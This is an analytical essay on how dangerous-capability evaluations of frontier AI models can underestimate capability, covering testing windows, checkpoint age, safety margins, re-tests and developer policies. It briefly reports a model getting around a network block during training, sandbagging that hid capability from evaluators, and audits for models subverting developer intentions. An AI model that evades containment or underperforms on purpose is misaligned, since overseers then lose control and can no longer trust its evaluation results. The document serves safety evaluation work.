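Safety engineers sometimes support a single claim with two different arguments. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) works out how much the second argument adds. The claim it analyzes is that a safety system fails less than once in every 1,000 times it is needed. The first argument is that testers have run the system thousands of times without a failure. This relies on an oracle, the method testers use to decide whether each result is correct. The second argument is a formal check that the program matches its specification, which relies on the specification being right.

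In one example, either argument alone leaves a 12% doubt about the claim, and the two together leave 4.5%. This is a large improvement, but less than the 1.4% doubt that multiplying the two would suggest. In another example, a faulty specification makes a faulty oracle more likely, and the second argument adds less. The formal check alone leaves a 12% doubt, testing alone leaves 7.4%, and the two together leave 6.2%.

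Littlewood and Wright also found cases in which good results lower confidence. In one, an assessor's confidence in the claim falls from 99.6% to 67% after 17,921 tests without a failure. A perfect record could mean that the system is excellent or that the oracle can't recognise failures. In this case, it raises the chance of a faulty oracle from 0.6% to 47%. A faulty oracle makes a faulty specification more likely, which in turn makes a faulty system more likely.

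Adding a second argument can also lower confidence. In another of Littlewood and Wright's examples, testing alone raises the assessor's confidence from 80% to 99.96%, and the formal check alone raises it to 96.6%. With both, confidence is 96.7%, so adding a successful check to the test results makes the assessor less confident. Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether real experts would hold beliefs like these, and they concede that some of the numbers look unrealistic. Their assumption that a faulty oracle passes everything probably makes the effect stronger.

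Low scores on dangerous-capability tests are ambiguous in the same way. Suppose a reviewer thinks a new model has a 90% chance of having all three dangerous capabilities, because its predecessor nearly did, and a 10% chance of having none. All three tests then give low scores. If an incapable model always scores low, and the miss rates are those from the earlier example, the reviewer should now estimate a 48% chance that the model is dangerous. Treating the three results as independent would lower that estimate to 11%.

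The reviewer should also raise their estimate of the chance that the campaign was weak from 20% to 58%. The low scores are still evidence of safety, unlike the perfect test record in Littlewood and Wright's extreme case. But the more surprising the scores are, the more the reviewer should ask about the scaffold and the checkpoint.

### How detection depends on test sensitivity

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) applies similar mathematics directly to capability tests. It places every test on a single scale of danger and estimates the model's level as the highest any test detects. Tests above the model's true level always fail, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. How far it falls short depends on test sensitivity, the rate at which tests detect danger at each level.

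If the sensitivity is a constant *λ*, the estimate settles at about 1/*λ* below the true level. A model at level *y*, above the threshold *T*, escapes detection with probability:

exp(−*λ*(*y* − *T*))

In one illustration, Bova and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 10 with a threshold of 5. With a fairly low but constant sensitivity, a model at level 10 has just under a 10% chance of going undetected. That chance rises to 40% when sensitivity is reduced to 0.1 above level 6, as might happen if evaluators lacked the resources to build harder tests.

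The first result fits a sensitivity of about 0.5, which gives a miss rate of 8%. If a short testing window halved the sensitivity to 0.25 at every level, the miss rate would rise to 29%, and the average underestimate would double from two levels to four. A testing campaign that halved the sensitivity in every domain would have this effect in each one. Bova and colleagues don't model that case; they use a single scale of danger and leave open how several capability estimates relate to each other. They also warn that the sensitivity of real tests is hard to estimate, and that real tests can produce false alarms.

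Their formula also assumes that test results are independent of one another. Under this assumption, doubling the number of tests at every level squares the miss rate, so 8% becomes less than 1%. Eckhardt and Lee's work gives a reason to doubt the assumption. Suppose one campaign in five has only a tenth of the normal sensitivity because of a bad scaffold. Such a campaign will miss the model at level 10 about 78% of the time, which raises the overall miss rate to 22%. Doubling the number of tests in every campaign lowers this to 13%, whereas squaring 22% would give 5%. Almost all the remaining misses come from the campaigns with the bad scaffold.

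## Choosing when to test, how much margin to add and what to re-test

When a developer has fixed the release date, evaluators can lengthen the testing window only by starting earlier, on an older checkpoint. The extra weeks reduce the underestimate caused by limited elicitation but increase the one caused by testing an older checkpoint. Charnock and colleagues see this problem even with the European Union's minimum of 20 business days, because a developer may change the model considerably in that time.

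### How long the window should be

A simple model shows how the two shortfalls trade off (all its numbers are invented). Evaluators who do no elicitation miss 20 points of a checkpoint's capability, and each week of work halves what they still miss. Meanwhile, the developer's post-training adds 2 points a week. If evaluators work on one checkpoint for the last *t* weeks before release, the total shortfall in points is:

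20 × 2^(−*t*) + 2*t*

The shortfall is 12 points with a one-week window, falls to a low of 8.5 points at about 2.8 weeks, and rises again to 12.3 points at six weeks. The six-week campaign therefore misses slightly more capability than the one-week campaign, although most readers of a report would trust the six-week result far more.

Any window between two and four weeks comes within a point of the best result, so the EU's minimum would work well in this example. The best window is shorter when the model is improving faster. It is 3.8 weeks if post-training adds 1 point a week and 1.8 weeks if it adds 4.

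The best testing window can also differ between domains, because a final month of training on programming problems makes cyber test results outdated sooner than results from a written biology exam. A single delivery date for all evaluators will then be too early for some tests or too late for others.

Evaluators don't know either rate when they start. Scores from earlier snapshots give a rough idea of how fast the model is improving, but evaluators learn how much elicitation adds only by doing it. Gains also come in jumps, when somebody finds a fault, so no real campaign will follow the curve closely.

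### Ways around the conflict

The two shortfalls conflict only if evaluators keep testing one checkpoint while training continues until release. The table compares some alternatives, using the same invented rates.

| Plan | Elicitation shortfall | Checkpoint shortfall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint for the last six weeks | 0.3 | 12 | 12.3 |
| One checkpoint for the last 2.8 weeks | 2.9 | 5.6 | 8.5 |
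| The finished model for three weeks, with the release delayed | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Six weeks, with a new checkpoint for the last week, if all earlier work carries over | 0.3 | 2 | 2.3 |
| The same plan, if earlier work is worth half as much on the new checkpoint | 1.8 | 2 | 3.8 |

The simplest fix is to delay the release until evaluators have tested the final model. The developer loses sales in the meantime, and a rival may launch first. But developers do sometimes hold models back. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes two pauses at OpenAI. In August 2026, the company said it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training its most capable models after one of them got around a network block. It also stopped evaluating those models during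 the second pause, so testers gained no time. Still, a company that can stop training for 11 days to investigate an incident could also pause to let evaluators finish.

Evaluators can carry their work over to a new checkpoint without a delay by building their scaffold and repairing their tests on an early version, then moving everything to later versions as the developer produces them. OpenAI says in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that it has supported outside evaluations of early checkpoints since GPT-4. For o3, outside assessors received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, according to OpenAI's answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). Before GPT-4o, more than 100 red-teamers worked with successive snapshots for several months, as the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* records. However, red-teaming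 doesn't produce a score to compare with a threshold.

Early access solves the problem only if evaluators get enough days with the last version to run their repaired tests. On every new checkpoint, evaluators should run the easiest tasks first and read the failures to check whether the old scaffold still works. If none of the work on earlier checkpoints carries over to the last version, the plan in the table is no better than a one-week window.

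Evaluators can also schedule tests independently of releases. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies shared their most capable internal models at the time, along with the models' raw chains of thought. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of what the companies are releasing. This lets evaluators prepare between rounds and start when they are ready. But if a developer finishes and releases a model between rounds, the latest available results will be for an older model.

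### Setting a safety margin

A developer that uses a safety margin clears a model only if its score plus the margin is below the danger threshold. The margin has to cover how far the developer expects the score to fall short of the model's actual capability, with some extra in case the gap is larger.

With the best window in the example, the expected shortfall is 8.5 points. As in the earlier calculation, a common error and a separate error in each domain each have a standard deviation of 10 points, or 14.1 combined. To keep the chance that the true shortfall exceeds the margin at 5%, the developer has to add 23.3 points (1.645 × 14.1) to the expected shortfall, for a margin of about 32. With a threshold of 60, the developer could clear only models that score below 28.

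A margin that assumes independent errors is too small because it leaves out most or all of the common error. Testers usually estimate uncertainty from visible scatter, such as differences between repeated runs or between domains. A common error moves all those scores together, so it doesn't add to the scatter. The testers would see a standard deviation of 10 points and add a margin of 16.4 points when they need 23.3. The true shortfall would then exceed the margin 12% of the time, more than twice as often as they intended.

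Pooling the domains makes this worse. Testers who average five scores and treat the errors as independent would add a margin of 10.4 points, but they need 18.0. Their margin would be too small 17% of the time.

Correlation alone doesn't always require a bigger margin. If the developer wants a 95% chance that none of the five domains exceeds its own margin, it needs to allow 32.8 points for uncertainty in each domain when the errors are independent, but only about 31.5 when they are correlated as in the example. The developer does need to include the full size of the common error, which it can't learn from a single campaign. To find it, the developer has to retest some older models thoroughly and compare the new scores with the original ones.

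Even a margin based on past retests can be too small for the next model. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so the shortfall from a fixed token cap has probably been growing. A margin in percentage points also works poorly for tests that a model always fails. After the first checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview failed every attempt at *Cooling Tower*, a reader would have had little basis for choosing a margin.

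A margin large enough to be safe will also stop some harmless models. The developer then has to add safeguards those models don't need, and customers with legitimate questions about biology or security may get refusals. These drawbacks give the developer a reason to shrink the margin once it sees a score it doesn't like, so it should set the margin before testing starts.

### When a recent checkpoint is good enough

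A developer doesn't need to test the final model if it has properly tested a recent version and the score was so far below the threshold that later training could not plausibly make up the difference, because another full round of tests would add little. This argument is sensible, but it depends on several conditions.

The tested checkpoint has to include most of the model's post-training. A version that has had 90% of the first large-scale training run and all of the post-training would probably be very similar to the final model. An early checkpoint is more likely to have had something like 80% of the first training run and 70% of the post-training, and the missing 30% of post-training may matter a great deal. The margin also has to cover weak elicitation. If a developer needs a full 20-point margin to account for later training, it has to add more to account for a weak scaffold.

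Whether a developer can rely on tests of an earlier version also depends on its own policy. In 2024, Anthropic's scaling policy relied on a buffer between rounds of testing and didn't require tests of the final model, so testing a slightly older version was consistent with it. OpenAI's framework at the time relied on evaluating the models OpenAI released, including at every doubling of effective computing power during training. A company that has promised to test the final model can't later cite a buffer to excuse not doing so, even if the buffer would have justified a different policy.

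Testing the final model also simplifies the safety case, because the developer can point to the results directly and reviewers don't have to judge how much the last weeks of training might have added. If an earlier checkpoint scores 20 and the threshold is 60, reviewers may be willing to make that judgement, but if it scores 45, they would have good reason to ask for a test of the final model.

### Running a short re-test on the final model

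As a middle option between repeating the full campaign on the final model and not testing it, the developer can run a small set of tests on both the final model and the earlier checkpoint, using the same scaffold, token budget and number of attempts. The difference between the two scores estimates how much later training added, and the developer can add it to the earlier checkpoint's result from the full campaign.

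The estimate is rough if the task set is small. If each version attempts 50 tasks and succeeds on about 45% of them, the difference between their scores has a margin of error of about 19 points at 95% confidence. Giving both versions the same tasks reduces this margin, because only tasks on which their results differ contribute to the uncertainty. If their results differ on 15% of the tasks, the margin falls to about 11 points. Even then, a developer that sees no change can't rule out a gain of 8 points, which is how much o1's score on software problems rose between its near-final checkpoint and its December update.

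A re-test can also miss an improvement. If later training changes the model's tool format, the old scaffold may lower the final model's score enough to cancel a real gain. Late safety training may also hide a gain if the final version refuses more often, so evaluators need helpful-only versions of both checkpoints. A re-test with the same scaffold also repeats any elicitation fault that affected the first campaign, so it would miss the same capability again.

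Since time is short, evaluators have to choose which tests to repeat. They should start with the domain in which the model scored closest to a threshold. They should then repeat the tests that the developer's latest changes are most likely to affect. For example, after further training in instruction following, they should repeat the agentic tasks before the written questions. OpenAI did almost the opposite with o1 when it tested the release version for refusals but kept the hacking scores from the earlier checkpoint.

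Testing the final model only on the tasks that the earlier checkpoint failed saves money but can overstate its improvement. Some of those failures were bad luck, so the final model will succeed on a few of the tasks even if it is no better. Evaluators can correct for this by running the earlier checkpoint on the same tasks again.

OpenAI has adopted part of this approach. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes automated tests meant to keep pace with frequent model updates, supplemented by in-depth reviews. Automated tests can't replace trials in which novices do laboratory work, so where such trials are needed, the developer has to rely on a margin or delay the release. The Frontier Model Forum's doubts about such methods are also a reason to treat a re-test as a way to detect large changes rather than as proof that nothing has changed.

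### Stopping when scores level off

Evaluators can reduce the elicitation shortfall by plotting the score after each round of work and continuing until the curve is flat, rather than stopping after a fixed number of days.

Evaluators can also use the curve to estimate how much capability is still missing. In the example, each week's gain is half the previous one (10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25 points), so the capability still missing always equals the latest gain. Evaluators who gained 2.5 points last week could expect to gain another 2.5 in total. The estimate is much larger if the gains shrink more slowly. If each week's gain is three-quarters of the previous one, a gain of 2.5 points leaves another 7.5 to come.

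The scale of a graph can lead evaluators to stop testing too early, especially when they are choosing a token budget. In AISI's example, a score rises from 5% to 30% between 2 million and 50 million tokens, or about 5.4 points per doubling. On a linear scale, the curve looks nearly flat by the end, because going from 40 to 50 million tokens adds less than 2 points. Evaluators should instead plot the score against the number of doublings, since doubling the budget again to 100 million would still add 5.4 points.

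A flat curve shows only that the methods evaluators have tried are no longer helping. In the sandbagging contest, a curve of Cedar's score against hours of prompting could have looked flat until the team tried fine-tuning. So before stopping, evaluators should try at least one different method, such as a new type of scaffold or a small amount of fine-tuning.

The rule also works only if the release date can move. If scores are still rising on the last day, evaluators can't apply the rule, and the developer must either extend the window or treat the model as over the threshold. Including the curve in the report at least lets readers see whether scores were still rising when testing ended.

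### Asking a second team to beat the result

The developer can give a second team different conditions, such as a later checkpoint or a larger token budget, and also explicitly ask it to get a higher valid score than the first team. The second team then has a reason to look for scaffolds the first team didn't think of, and the size of any improvement shows how much the first team missed.

The overlap between the faults that the two teams find can also help estimate how many remain. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking one catch and checking how many fish in a second catch are marked. Suppose one team finds 20 fixable faults, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10, or 30 faults. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five are left. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will find the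 obvious faults and may miss the same difficult ones. The method works only if the teams search separately before they compare notes.

The second team may also challenge how the developer interpreted its evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July 2026. METR saw a private version of the Risk Report and other unpublished data. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from those models were low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. A second set of tests might not have uncovered this disagreement, because it was about whether the existing evidence put the models past the threshold.

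### Using one domain to estimate the others

If there isn't enough time to test every domain thoroughly, evaluators can test one thoroughly and use the gap between its rushed and thorough scores to correct the other domains' scores. In the earlier example, finding that the cyber score was 20 points too low raised the estimate for biology by only 10 points.

Applying the whole gap from one domain to another is crude. Suppose the 20-point gap in cyber consists of 12 points from repairing the code that reads tool calls, 5 from a larger token budget and 3 from a prompt about hacking (these numbers are also invented). The repair probably matters for every test that uses the same tools, including some in biology and AI research. The larger budget may help with other long tasks. The prompt has no obvious use outside cyber, and none of the three would change scores on a written biology exam much.

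Once evaluators know what caused an underestimate, they can often install the repaired code in the other domains and rerun the tasks instead of estimating a correction. This takes computing power but little specialist time. The thorough test is therefore more useful for finding faults to fix in every domain than for calculating a general correction.

A small shortfall in one domain is weak evidence about the others. If OpenAI had fine-tuned gpt-oss only for cyber, where the gains were slight, it might have concluded that biology needed no correction. A large shortfall in one domain is a good reason to re-test the others, but they may need re-testing even when the shortfall is small.

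### What current rules require

The EU's code is more specific about time than about the version evaluators should test. Charnock and colleagues explain that it requires "appropriate" access, which developers can provide by following best practice, the state of the art or more innovative methods. Besides the 20 business days, evaluation teams should receive the system prompt, training data, test sets and past results where relevant to the risk and the method. The code also covers elicitation, to minimise the risk that evaluators underestimate a model or miss sandbagging.

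The code's rules for monitoring after release call for access to the versions with the fewest safety mitigations, along with their chains of thought. Charnock and colleagues infer from this that outside evaluators probably need the same versions, and checkpoints too, before release. They don't mention a maximum age for the checkpoint. A developer could therefore give evaluators 20 days with a version that it then trains for another month, which would meet the time requirement but make the checkpoint shortfall worse.

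Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access to make the code's requirements more concrete:

| Level | Main access | Minimum time | When it may be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checkpoints and helpful-only versions, through prompts | 20 business days | Minor updates or low-risk models |
| 2 | Fine-tuning, log-probabilities and control over sampling as well | 20 business days | Large gains in capability |
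| 3 | The model's internal workings as well | More than 20 business days | Major advances, or when the release depends on the results |

They think developers can clearly meet the second level today. The first level's 20 days seem hard to apply to minor updates. A developer that updates its model every three weeks would always release a new version before evaluators had finished with the last one. Short automated re-tests seem more realistic between major releases.

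METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes two relevant commitments that developers' policies share. Developers intend to test in a way that doesn't underestimate a model's full capabilities, and they set out when and how often they will test, for example before deployment, during training and after deployment. Committing to full elicitation helps with rushed testing, while the commitment on frequency helps with old checkpoints. A developer can keep the commitment on frequency but break the one on elicitation by testing often but briefly.

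OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that risk assessment "may take place throughout" a model's life, including during development and after release. This permits repeated testing but doesn't require a particular schedule. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports a firmer rule for OpenAI's published safety reports in the EU. OpenAI reconsiders at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating, and it must revise them if post-training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. If OpenAI applies this rule consistently, old results shouldn't stay in the reports for long after an update, but evaluators still get no extra time to test before the update is released.

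According to The Decoder, OpenAI's framework also says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections. This makes delay a less dependable remedy, because OpenAI would be under the most pressure to cut a testing window short when a rival launches such a model.

Anthropic's published practice is to test the release candidate as well as earlier snapshots, which limits how much early checkpoints cause it to underestimate capability. Google DeepMind's published practice concerns elicitation, where it aims to match the effort attackers would make. Each company's practice would be stronger if it added the other's commitment, because testing the right version too briefly can produce scores as misleading as those from a thorough test of the wrong one.

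### OpenAI's staged reviews

In November 2026, OpenAI divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model moves to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards, 日本時事新聞 reports. This lets evaluators test at several points, rather than once shortly before launch.

During research, the model runs in an environment cut off from the internet. Before employees can use it outside that environment, OpenAI tests its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and how easily people can monitor it. Some tests replay records of earlier Codex work to see how the new model behaves. OpenAI also installs the same filters against cyber and biological misuse that it uses for the public. Internal use then provides more evidence, because staff give the model real work and monitoring systems record warnings.

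Before public release, OpenAI runs further alignment and safety evaluations and tests the safeguards with an automated attack system. It also gives its most capable models to outside testers. Staff look again at the warnings from internal use to check whether the underlying model's behaviour has changed.

Staged reviews would help with capability testing if evaluators built their scaffolds at the first review and kept using them through the last. They could then start testing the final model after months of preparation. But the early reviews focus on whether the model will escape or misbehave, not on how much it could help an attacker. A model can pass an alignment test easily and still be able to break into a corporate network when a user asks it to.

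In September, OpenAI had proposed an even earlier checkpoint for safety evidence, arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. If that documentation included capability scores, evaluators would get regular readings during the stage of training that changes a model most, and could estimate how fast their results go out of date. OpenAI accepts that this kind of evidence slows releases, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, IT之家's Chinese report on the November policy.

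### Embedded evaluators

An outside evaluator who works inside the company for months can follow a model from one checkpoint to the next. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced pilot agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that, depending on the task, they receive "model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data" and other internal resources.

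The four organisations have different jobs. Mowshowitz gives the details:

- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will examine whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would detect it if they did.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can sample relevant checkpoints and design its own elicitation experiments within the agreed scope.
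- Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, with a follow-up of about eight weeks planned for early 2027.
- Goodfire will study models' internal workings during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

The initial assessments focus on alignment and safeguards, so they don't directly correct a low score in biology or cyber. METR's access is the closest to what capability evaluators need, because it covers several checkpoints and lets METR keep changing the elicitation method. With the same access, a cyber team could measure how much its scaffold adds at each checkpoint and how much training adds from one checkpoint to the next.

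Some safety researchers are disappointed with the programme. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objects that the assessors have narrow scopes and can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that the assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

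An employee may know that a tested version went through another month of training, or that a colleague got a much higher score with a different scaffold, but Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can, however, disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An evaluator with that job could ask which version each score came from and whether testing ended because the results had levelled off or because the deadline had arrived.

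METR has already had deep access in one capability domain at Anthropic. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it used unpublished data to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said that METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviewed researchers, and that this work was separate from the embedded evaluators Anthropic has pledged. Interviews and internal productivity data can help correct a shared bias because they don't depend on METR's own scaffold or a few days of testing, but researchers may misjudge how much a model helps them. Readers also can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative,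 saying that it could help other developers move faster.
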